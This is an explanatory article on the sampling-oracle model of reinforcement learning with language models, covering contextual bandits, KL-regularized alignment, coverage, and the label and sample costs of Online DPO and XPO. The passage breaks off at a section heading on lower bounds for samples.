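# The Sampling-Oracle Model of Reinforcement Learning with Language Models

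## Language-model alignment as a contextual bandit

The sampling-oracle model is a mathematical framework for working out what resources are needed to improve a language model by reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program tries things, receives feedback and adjusts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) introduced it in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* to measure separately how much feedback training needs and how many responses a computer has to generate during training. The framework builds on an older description of the training problem, the contextual bandit.

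A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to these probabilities. Alignment, as used here, is further training that shifts a base model's probabilities towards responses that people or an automatic check rate highly. The base model, written π_ref, has already learned from a large body of text and often from example answers. When the ratings come from people, this training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

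### Prompts, responses and rewards

In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, picks one action and observes a reward for that action only, so its choices determine what it can learn. *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news site, where the context is a reader's profile, the action is the article displayed, and the reward is whether the reader clicks. The site does not observe whether the same reader would have clicked on a different article. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor, who observes only the effect of the treatment given.

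Language-model alignment fits this description as follows:

- The context is the prompt, x.
- The action is the whole response, y, however long it is.
- The policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, is the language model itself. It gives each response a probability π(y|x).
- The reward is a number r(x, y) from a human rater or a verifier, such as a program that checks formal proofs.

Practitioners used this description before theorists did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls its training set-up a "bandit environment" that presents a customer's prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

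Foster and colleagues depart from the textbook bandit in two ways. First, their learner may ask for feedback on several responses to the same prompt and may return to a prompt later. Second, they evaluate only the final policy, so a poor response during training uses up a rating but carries no other penalty. Zhu and colleagues instead add up the reward that the learner forgoes in every round, because a news site loses a click each time it shows the wrong article.

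### Why one step is enough

A language model writes token by token, so a response can also be treated as a series of actions instead of a single one. Generation is then a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a learner moves through a series of states and each action leads to a new one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns the entire reward to the token that marks the end of the response and zero to every token before it.

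Much of the difficulty of general reinforcement learning comes from not knowing where actions lead. A robot on unfamiliar ground, for example, has to learn what each motor signal does. In text generation, the transitions are deterministic and known in advance. If the text so far is "The capital of" and the next token is "France", the next state is always "The capital of France". A learner that wants feedback on a particular 200-token response can therefore write out that response and submit it.

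Nothing is lost, either, by choosing the response in one go. A response of H tokens a₁, …, a_H has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(a₁|x) · π(a₂|x, a₁) · … · π(a_H|x, a₁, …, a_{H−1})

Any way of choosing tokens one after another is therefore also a way of choosing whole responses, and vice versa. This is why Foster and colleagues call the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, meaning that a learner needs the same amount of feedback under either description. The two descriptions may still differ in how easy they are to compute with.

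*CPGD* (2025), which proposes a training method for language models, drops the transition rule for the same reason, but only for single-turn dialogue. In a longer conversation, or when a model runs a program and reads the output, the learner receives text it did not choose and cannot predict, so a single step no longer describes the whole exchange.

### Scores and comparisons

Feedback comes in two forms. The first is an absolute reward, which is a score for one response. For example, a proof checker gives 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, and a human rater might give a mark out of ten. Foster and colleagues work with absolute rewards between 0 and a maximum R_max, and they allow noisy scores whose average is the true reward r(x, y).

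A pairwise preference is a judgment that one response is better than another. RLHF normally uses preferences because, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) explains, they make the annotators' work easier. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

To get from preferences back to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

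P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, both responses are equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the better response is chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. A learner can use a set of recorded choices to search for the reward function that makes those choices most probable. RLHF systems usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts the ratings, in this way.

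The assumption is strong. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so real preferences are noisy. But the Bradley-Terry model treats every disagreement as random error around a single scale of quality, even when people want different things. Foster and colleagues state that their main algorithms extend to preference feedback, but this alone doesn't determine how many more labels the algorithms would need.

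### Staying close to the base model

A learner that simply maximized average reward could go wrong in at least two ways, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that strays too far will end up exploiting its errors. The policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer and lose all variety. The standard remedy is to charge the new policy for moving away from the base model. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The KL-regularized reward is then

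J_β(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where both averages run over prompts and over responses from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already stated RLHF as a contextual bandit with this objective. Foster and colleagues adopt it too, and their learner succeeds if its final policy comes within a small tolerance ε of the highest achievable value of J_β.

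This objective has an exact solution. If the policy may be any distribution at all, the best one is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum, in other words, is the base model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

The proof starts by taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt cancels the terms with π_ref and leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

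Lowering β shifts more probability to the response with the higher reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the base model gives probability 0.9 to the one with reward 0 and 0.1 to the one with reward 1. At β = 0.5, the weight of the better response grows by a factor of exp(2), about 7.39, while the other keeps its weight of 0.9. The better response then has probability 0.739/(0.9 + 0.739), or about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.9996.

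| β | Weight multiplier for the better response | Its probability under π* | KL-regularized reward of π* | KL-regularized reward of always giving the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.159 | −1.303 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.247 | −0.151 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

The base model scores 0.1 at every β, since it incurs no penalty and gives the better response a tenth of the time. Always giving the better response is therefore worse than no training at β = 0.5, but almost exactly optimal at β = 0.1. Theorists mostly care about small β, because a larger β prevents training from producing behavior that the base model rarely shows.

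Adding the same constant to both rewards would not change the optimal policy in the example, because the extra factor cancels against Z(x). It would not change any Bradley-Terry probability either. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, but the optimal policy depends on the rewards only through these differences.

### Passive and active exploration

A learner that does not yet know the rewards cannot use the formula for π* directly. It has to collect feedback, so it must choose which responses to get feedback on.

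Passive exploration leaves that decision to chance. The learner samples responses from its current policy, gets them rated, updates the policy and samples again, so variety comes only from the policy's own randomness. This works well when good responses turn up reasonably often. Suppose instead that the better response in the example above had a base probability of one in a million. At β = 0.05 the optimal policy would still give it 99.8% of the time, but a learner sampling from the base model would need about a million draws, on average, to see it once and learn that it is better.

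Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved this intuition correct for a bandit with only two actions. They studied Online DPO, a method that fits the policy to all comparisons so far and draws the next pair of responses from that policy. With a badly chosen base model, there is a fixed probability that every policy Online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

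Active exploration means choosing responses because their ratings would be informative. The best-known principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the learner assigns each response the highest reward that the evidence so far allows, then tries the response that looks best. The learner either finds a good response or, if the guess was too optimistic, gets a rating that removes a large uncertainty. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle by describing each pair of responses with a feature vector and adding a bonus that is larger in directions that earlier comparisons have covered poorly.

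There is some evidence that deliberate exploration helps in real models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the uncertainty of its reward model to choose which responses to compare. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. Active exploration accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the new method also updated the model continually and changed the update rule. A larger model simulated the raters, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula by construction.

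An exploration bonus does not guarantee exploration, however. One common bonus rewards the learner for estimating that a high KL-regularized reward is attainable. Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that under the KL penalty this bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The learner can collect it by raising its estimates for all responses to a prompt by the same constant, which cancels as described earlier. The bonus can work only if something else fixes the overall level of the rewards.

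### What bandit theory measures

Bandit theory mainly measures how many interactions with the environment a problem requires, which Foster and Rakhlin call its statistical complexity. They say they do not treat computational complexity in reinforcement learning systematically. This emphasis makes sense for a doctor or a news site, because patients and readers are scarce and a computer can compare a dozen options almost instantly.

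The number of interactions need not grow with the number of possible responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, the learner has only d weights to estimate, and the feedback it needs depends on d. Ratings of a few responses then help predict the rewards of unrated ones. But the learner must still search for a useful response to have rated, and statistical complexity counts only the interactions, not the computation spent on this search. An optimistic algorithm that scores every possible response before each interaction therefore has the same statistical complexity as one that finds the same response instantly.

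With text, the obstacle is that there are too many possible responses to search. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a response has H = 100 of them, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. No computer can list them all. The sum Z(x) in the formula for π* runs over the same set, so even a learner that knew every reward could not compute the optimal probabilities by adding up terms.

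Zhu and colleagues avoided listing the actions by assuming a subroutine that returns the highest-scoring action for any set of weights. Fast search methods of this kind exist for a catalogue of articles, but a language model does not come with one for its responses. Foster and colleagues found that earlier active methods for language models either enumerate all responses or minimize a training objective that nobody knows how to minimize efficiently, even in the simplest cases. A language model can, however, generate a random response to a prompt with little computation. Foster and colleagues call this operation a sampling oracle and base their measure of computation on it.

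## What the sampling oracle returns and what is counted

In the theory of algorithms, an oracle is a box that answers one kind of question. An algorithm can query the box but cannot look inside it, and theorists measure the algorithm's efficiency by the number of queries it makes. Foster and colleagues use two such boxes, one for the language model and one for the source of feedback, and they count the queries to each separately.

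### What the learner knows and what it can ask

Before training, the learner knows which prompts, responses and policy parameters are possible. It does not know the base model's probabilities, the rewards, or the features φ(x, y), which are d numbers that describe a response y to a prompt x. During training it receives random prompts of the kind the final policy will face, and it can make the following queries.

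| Query | What the learner submits | What it receives | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling query | A prompt x | A random response y from the base model, with its features φ(x, y) | T_comp |
| Strong sampling query | A prompt x and parameters θ | A random response y from the policy π_θ, with its features φ(x, y) | T_comp |
| Reward query | A prompt x and a response y | A possibly noisy reward between 0 and R_max, whose average is r(x, y) | T_data |

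The framework has two versions, one with a weak oracle and one with a strong oracle. The strong oracle includes the weak one, because setting θ = 0 gives the base model. Foster and colleagues designed their algorithms to need only the weak oracle, but proved their lower bounds for learners that have the strong one. Both the algorithms and the lower bounds therefore apply under either oracle.

Any language model can serve as the weak oracle. The strong oracle is harder to provide because the policy π_θ changes the probabilities of whole responses, and there may be no model of the same kind that generates from π_θ one token at a time.

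A learner finds out the features of a response only when the sampling oracle returns that response, so it is guessing when it submits a response of its own for a rating.

The learner must come within the tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. T_data(ε, δ) is the total number of reward queries it needs to do this, and T_comp(ε, δ) is the total number of sampling queries.

### Linear softmax policies

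The parameters θ are d weights, one for each feature. In a linear softmax policy, they change the base model's probabilities as follows:

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β) / Z_θ(x)

Here ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. The formula is the same as the one for the optimal policy π*, except that this linear score replaces the reward and Z_θ(x) replaces Z(x).

For example, suppose a prompt asks why a theorem is true and has only three possible responses: a bare assertion with reward 0, a worked example with reward 0.5 and a proof with reward 1. The first feature marks the worked example and the second marks the proof. With β = 0.25 and θ = (0.5, 1), the scores equal the rewards, so π_θ is the optimal policy.

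| Response | Features | Base probability | Weight multiplier | Probability under π_θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | (0, 0) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.426 |
| Worked example | (1, 0) | 0.09 | 7.39 | 0.315 |
| Proof | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 54.60 | 0.259 |

Real training usually changes the features as well as the weights on them. Foster and colleagues defend keeping the features fixed because the linear class can describe a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer, and because there is some evidence that fine-tuning a deep network works in roughly this way, with the features hardly changing. They treat the linear case as a starting point and leave general nonlinear policies as an open problem.

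### What each assumption does

The theorems rest on several assumptions about the policies and the feedback:

- Realizability: the optimal policy belongs to the class that the learner searches, so some parameter setting θ* gives exactly π*. Without this assumption, even a perfect search of the class could miss the optimum.
- Bounded sizes: the feature vector of a response has length at most 1, θ has length at most B, and two responses to the same prompt differ in reward by at most R_max. These bounds limit how much any one response can matter. They also mean that the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(R_max/β).
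- A convex parameter set that contains zero: convexity means that any mixture of two allowed settings is also allowed, which helps when fitting θ to data. Including zero puts the base model in the class.
- A penalty β no larger than R_max: otherwise the optimal policy could not raise any probability by more than a factor of e, about 2.72. Good responses would then already be fairly common in the base model, and passive exploration would find them with little feedback.
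- Feedback that is right on average: random errors cancel out over many ratings. A consistent error would not, and the learner would treat it as part of the reward.

Realizability is the most powerful of these, because it turns the search for a policy into the estimation of d numbers. To see why, take two responses y and y′ to the same prompt. Under the optimal policy, the ratio of their probabilities is the base model's ratio times exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β). Under π_θ*, it is the base model's ratio times exp(⟨θ*, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩/β). The two policies are the same, so

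r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩

Only the differences need to be linear in the features, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels.

### The two counts in Online DPO

Online DPO is perhaps the simplest algorithm that fits the framework. In the version for absolute rewards, each round has three steps:

1. Choose the θ that best explains the ratings so far. For every rated pair, compare the predicted difference ⟨θ, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)⟩ with the observed difference r₁ − r₂, and minimize the sum of the squared errors.
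2. Take a new prompt and draw two responses from π_θ.
3. Get both responses rated and add them to the data.

Each round uses two strong sampling queries and two reward queries. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has made 20,000 of each, so T_comp = T_data.

The counts are equal because Online DPO requests a rating for every response it draws, which can require many ratings. In the example above, suppose that the learner has ratings for the bare assertion and the worked example but has not yet seen the proof. It can infer from these ratings that the first weight is 0.5, but it can infer nothing about the second. If the second weight stays at 0, the proof's probability falls from 1% to about 0.6%, because the worked example has become more likely. The learner then needs about 160 draws, on average, to see the proof, and as many ratings.

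A different learner could keep sampling from the base model and look at each response's features before asking for feedback. It would discard the bare assertion and the worked example because it already knows their rewards. The proof would appear after about 100 draws on average, and the learner would request one rating. A single count of interactions would not show that this learner needed many samples but only one rating. Foster and colleagues prove that some saving of ratings is possible in general, but that the number of samples must still be large when the base model rarely produces good responses.

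### Why samples stand in for computation

Proving that a task needs a long running time is very hard, and most such proofs depend on an assumption about computational complexity, such as P ≠ NP. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) explains that lower bounds on the number of oracle queries often need no such assumption, because an oracle model treats information, rather than computation, as the scarce resource. Foster and colleagues call T_comp an information-theoretic proxy for computational efficiency in this sense.

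The approach goes back to the 1970s, when Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin studied how fast any algorithm can minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) function. In their model, an algorithm can query the function at a point and learn how it behaves there. *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) describes how they proved lower bounds on the number of queries needed. For an algorithm that is supposed to succeed within T queries, they constructed a function that agrees with every answer the algorithm has received but whose minimum it has not found. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, later found tight bounds for several classes of functions when the answers are noisy.

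The same reasoning applies to sampling. If every response so far has been a bare assertion or a worked example, the learner cannot tell whether the proof earns a high reward or none, and more computing time on those responses would not help.

Another precedent is the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced for learning from noisy data. The learner submits a function and receives its approximate average over the data, rather than seeing individual examples. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) reports that, for several central problems, the lower bounds on queries closely match the running times of the best known algorithms. This is good evidence that a query count can reflect a problem's computational difficulty. The sampling oracle is much newer and does not yet have comparable evidence to support it.

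Each query takes at least one step of computation, so a lower bound on T_comp is also a lower bound on running time. But a low T_comp does not guarantee a fast algorithm, because the learner could make a few queries and then spend a very long time analyzing the answers. T_comp also counts all responses equally, although a response of 10,000 tokens takes far more computation to generate than one of ten.

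### How it compares with other oracles

Researchers on bandits and reinforcement learning had already used several other oracles. Each one assumes that a different part of the problem is easy.

| Oracle | What the learner submits | What it receives | What the oracle makes easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling oracle | A prompt, and parameters in the strong version | A random response and its features | Generating plausible responses |
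| Action optimization oracle | A context and weights θ | The action with the highest score ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ | Searching through the actions |
| Regression oracle | Examples with observed rewards | The predictor with the smallest squared error | Fitting a model to data |
| Generative model in reinforcement learning | A state and an action | A random next state | Testing any situation at will |

Zhu and colleagues used the action optimization oracle for large sets of actions. In the theorem example, a learner that knew the right weights could find the proof with one call to this oracle, no matter how rarely the base model produced it. Fast versions of the oracle exist even for some sets too large to list, such as all the ways of pairing up the points of a network.

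*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that a related search over text, finding the base model's own most likely response, is NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. Sampling and optimization are about equally hard when the feature vectors of the responses form a convex set, but Foster and colleagues note that this is not true in general. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the features in advance.

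*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (Zhu and Mineiro, 2022) had already used a sampling oracle for bandits, which draws a random action from a fixed base distribution. The paper compares the learner with the best policy that raises no action's probability density above 1/h times its base value, so the learner is not compared with a policy that concentrates on a very rare action. The algorithm makes one sampling query and observes one loss per round, and its bound on total regret grows with the square root of 1/h. The learner therefore needs more feedback when the base distribution covers good actions poorly. Foster and colleagues ask whether extra samples can reduce this need for feedback.

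A regression oracle fits a predictor to data. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) assumes one that finds the predictor with the smallest weighted squared error, and calls this assumption very mild because such tasks are common in practice. With linear softmax policies and absolute rewards, fitting is ordinary least squares, so Foster and colleagues do not need to assume a separate oracle for it.

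Researchers do not agree on which supervised-learning oracle suits reinforcement learning in general. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) looked for the weakest sufficient one. They studied environments in which a small number of hidden states produce rich observations, such as images. A learner that must start every attempt from the beginning needs an oracle that predicts from pairs of observations, but an oracle that predicts from single observations is enough if the learner can return to an earlier observation. Both results require a mild condition on the environment.

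Their work suggests that we can judge the sampling oracle, too, by asking whether something weaker would be enough. Foster and colleagues call the weak oracle a minimal assumption because efficient sampling is arguably the defining property of language models that write token by token. They do not prove that the oracle is necessary.

In the last row of the table, "generative model" is the reinforcement learning term for a simulator of the environment and has nothing to do with language models. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with such a simulator can test any action in any state, which effectively removes the need to explore. In text generation, the simulator would add nothing, because the learner already knows which state each action leads to. The closest counterpart is the reward query, which lets the learner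 have any response rated. But exploration remains difficult because a prompt has far too many possible responses to test in turn, whereas Chen and colleagues mainly study problems with finite sets of states and actions and no assumed structure.

### Sharpening: the same idea without outside labels

The framework's immediate predecessor is Huang and colleagues' work on self-improvement, in which a model gets better by judging its own answers, a process they call sharpening. In their main theory, a response's score is the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and the aim is to train a new model that gives most of its probability to the highest-scoring response.

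This removes the need for outside labels. The base model already contains all the information the learner needs, and the only difficulty is finding it, so a single count is enough. In Huang and colleagues' sample-and-evaluate framework, the learner receives n random prompts, draws N responses to each, and is given the probability of every response it draws. The quantity counted is the total number of draws, m = n · N.

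The cost depends on how rare the best response is. If the base model gives it a probability of 1%, then 50 draws will miss it about 60% of the time, while 500 draws will miss it less than 1% of the time. Let C be an upper limit on the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the best response. Huang and colleagues proved that there are classes of models for which every algorithm in the framework needs at least on the order of

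m ≈ C · log|Π| / [ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))]

draws. Here |Π| is the number of models in the class, and success means giving the best response a probability above one half on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The threshold of one half matters because, above it, always choosing the most likely next token is certain to produce the best response.

A simple method nearly achieves this bound. The learner draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability and trains the new model on the responses it kept. Huang and colleagues also found ways to avoid the bound by changing its conditions. A learner needs fewer draws if it adjusts the number to each prompt. Active exploration can remove the dependence on C for some classes, including linear softmax models, but it uses a known feature map and can look up the probability of any response it chooses. This method is not available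 in the 2025 framework, where the features are hidden and every draw from a policy in the class counts.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models, including several from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. They used six tasks, which covered school and competition mathematics, logical reasoning, and college-level biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they drew 50 responses and kept the most likely one. They also tested an eighth model, fine-tuned for the purpose, on a number puzzle.

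The chosen response was more accurate than a single random response for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, it was more accurate for every model on at least one task and on every task for at least one model, but less accurate for some combinations. In some of these cases, the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. In others, such as GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method favored short answers that skipped the reasoning.

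Most of the gains appeared within the first 10 or 20 draws. This means that a more likely response was often good enough, even if it wasn't the most likely one, which 20 draws will probably miss if its probability is well below 5%. At least one of the 50 responses was almost always correct, which suggests that the models could produce more correct answers than they usually gave. But this is weak evidence for tasks with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, where 50 guesses would nearly always include the right one.

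The researchers then trained two of the models on the responses they had kept, using combinations that looked promising in the first experiment. The table gives the improvement in accuracy over greedy decoding with the original model.

| Model | Task | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Competition mathematics | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Logical reasoning | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
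| Phi-3.5-Mini | School mathematics | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Competition mathematics | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run. Still, they show that training can give a model some of the benefit of repeated sampling from a single response.

### Why the oracle returns features instead of log-probabilities

Huang and colleagues let the learner see the probability of each sampled response. Foster and colleagues return its features instead. The two are closely related. Taking logarithms in the formula for a linear softmax policy gives

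β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ − β log Z_θ(x)

Subtracting the same expression for another response y′ removes Z_θ(x), so the features are enough to compare two responses. The original DPO objective uses only such differences, so Online DPO can run in the framework. But the features alone do not determine log π_θ(y|x), which also depends on the base model's probability and on Z_θ(x), a sum over all responses. XPO, an active method, adds an exploration bonus to Online DPO that uses log π_θ(y|x), so a learner cannot compute XPO's objective directly from the oracle's answers.

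Foster and colleagues chose features because this makes their lower bounds easier to prove and because their algorithms need nothing more. Log-probabilities might give the learner more information, and a lower bound would then have to show that this information does not help.

The features must also be unknown at the start. A learner that knew them could search every possible response for informative ones and submit those for ratings without making any sampling queries. T_comp would then be zero, even though no computer could finish the search. The alternative is to let the learner know the features but request ratings only for responses that the oracle has returned. Foster and colleagues consider it more natural to hide the features.

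A developer with full access to a model can run any text through it and read off the model's internal features for that text and the text's probability, but the framework does not allow this. Even a slightly simpler version of Foster and colleagues' algorithm, which compares every response with one fixed response, falls outside the framework because it needs the fixed response's features for every prompt. Their lower bounds therefore do not automatically apply to a learner that can inspect responses of its choosing.

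For nonlinear policies, Foster and colleagues suggest an oracle that returns a response and its log-probability. They expect lower bounds to be harder to prove in that setting. Efficient algorithms may also need a further assumption, since it is unclear whether a learner could efficiently minimize even the DPO objective without a separate oracle for it.

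## Why few labels can still need many samples

When the base model rarely produces good responses, a learner may need very few labels (ratings or comparisons) to find a good policy but an enormous number of samples. Foster and colleagues measure this rarity with the coverage coefficient. They prove that in the worst case the number of sampling queries must grow with this coefficient, although the number of reward queries need not.

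### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the optimal policy gives a response and the probability that the base model gives it:

C_cov = maximum over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

A large C_cov means poor coverage. In the earlier example with three responses to a question about a theorem, the optimal policy raises the probability of the proof from 1% to 25.9%. No other response's probability rises by a larger factor, so C_cov is 25.9.

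The coefficient never exceeds exp(R_max/β), which follows from writing the ratio as exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). The denominator Z(x) is at least 1 because it is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the base model, and each term is at least 1.

The base model's probabilities also limit C_cov. Since π*(y|x) is at most 1, the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most 1/π_ref(y|x). If the base model gives the only good response a tenth of the time, then at β = 0.1, C_cov is at most about 10, far below the general cap of exp(10), or about 22,000.

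When β is small, the optimal policy gives nearly all its probability to the best responses. C_cov is then roughly the average number of draws from the base model needed to get one of them, so it depends on their total probability. If a theorem has 1,000 equally good proofs and the base model gives each a probability of 0.00001, their total probability is 1% and C_cov is about 100. With only one such proof, C_cov would be about 100,000.

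C_cov is defined by the worst case over prompts, so a single prompt whose good response is very rare makes it large, even if the base model does well on all the others.

### What passive exploration costs

Online DPO, which asks for feedback on whatever its current policy happens to produce, can need on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

labels, even with few features and a fixed tolerance. In other words, there are hard problems at each level of coverage up to the cap, if one ignores constants in the exponent. The bound comes from the two-action problem described earlier, in which Xie and colleagues showed that Online DPO can fail.

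In the proof, the better action has reward 1 and the other has reward ½. The base model gives the better action a probability of only exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 3.7 in a million at β = 0.01. The learner's policy class contains only the base model and the optimal policy, and the learner starts with the base model.

In nearly every round, both draws are the common action. The comparison is then between an action and itself, so the label is a coin flip under either policy. Both policies fit the data equally well, so Online DPO may keep the base model and draw from it again. With probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, this continues through the first 134,000 rounds.

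The proof relies on how Online DPO breaks ties. If the learner switched to the other policy when both fit equally well, it would draw the better action almost at once, but the DPO objective does not favor switching.

Foster and colleagues note that, with absolute rewards and linear softmax policies, the number of labels Online DPO needs is at most a polynomial in C_cov, the number of features d, R_max, 1/ε and log(1/δ). So when the other quantities are moderate, Online DPO needs very many labels only if coverage is poor.

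### How XPO explores

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues proposed, adds a reason to switch. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a new prompt, draw one response from the current policy and draw another, ỹ, from the base model.
2. Ask which response is better and add the answer to the data.
3. Choose the policy that minimizes the DPO loss plus α times the sum of log π(ỹ|x) over all the base-model responses so far.

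The DPO loss measures how badly a policy predicts the recorded comparisons. The extra term, weighted by α, is the exploration bonus. Among policies that predict the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favors the one that gives the least probability to responses the base model has already produced. That policy gives more probability to other responses, which the learner will then try.

It is less obvious why this counts as optimism, since the bonus contains no estimate of a reward. For a linear softmax policy, however, taking logarithms gives

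−β log π_θ(ỹ|x) = β log Z_θ(x) − ⟨θ, φ(x, ỹ)⟩ − β log π_ref(ỹ|x)

The first term is the highest KL-regularized reward that any policy could achieve if the scores under θ were the true rewards, the second is the score of the base model's response, and the last does not depend on θ. The bonus therefore favors parameters under which a policy could improve most on the base model. Adding a constant to every score changes the first two terms equally, and these changes cancel. The learner therefore cannot increase this bonus by raising all its estimates by the same amount, whereas it can increase the bonus that Li and colleagues criticized this way.

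In the two-action problem at β = 0.01, the common action's log-probability is almost 0 under the base model and about −37.5 under the optimal policy. XPO therefore switches to the optimal policy after one uninformative comparison. In the second round, it almost certainly draws the better action and compares it with the common one.

For linear softmax policies and absolute rewards, XPO needs at most about

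d²/ε²

labels, apart from logarithmic factors and powers of R_max. Coverage does not appear. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10,000, whether the base model produces a good response one time in ten or one time in a billion.

The argument for the bound relies on the learner being optimistic, meaning that it overestimates what its policy can achieve. If the policy falls well short of the optimum, the learner's reward estimates for that policy's responses must be wrong, and feedback on those responses reveals the error. With d features, responses can reveal errors in only about d independent directions, which gives one factor of d. The other factor of d comes from fitting d weights to noisy data. The 1/ε² factor is the usual one for averaging out noise, since halving the error takes four times as many labels.

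Xie and colleagues also proved a bound that does not require policies to be linear. It depends on a similarly named quantity, coverability, which compares the learner's policies with the best possible reference distribution instead of with the base model. In the two-action problem, a reference that gives each action probability 1/2 keeps every ratio at or below 2, however rarely the base model chooses the better action.

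Their experiment gives only weak evidence that the bonus helps in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences, and compared it with a model trained the same way without the bonus.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Without the bonus | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
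| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.46 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

The gains in chat are about two points, and the researchers warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates by three to four points. They also drew both responses from the current policy, although their own analysis suggests this can prevent adequate exploration. In the third round, they set the bonus to zero.

XPO's bound counts only labels. It assumes that the learner can find the policy that minimizes the objective in step 3, but the bonus makes this objective hard to minimize.

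### The lower bound on samples

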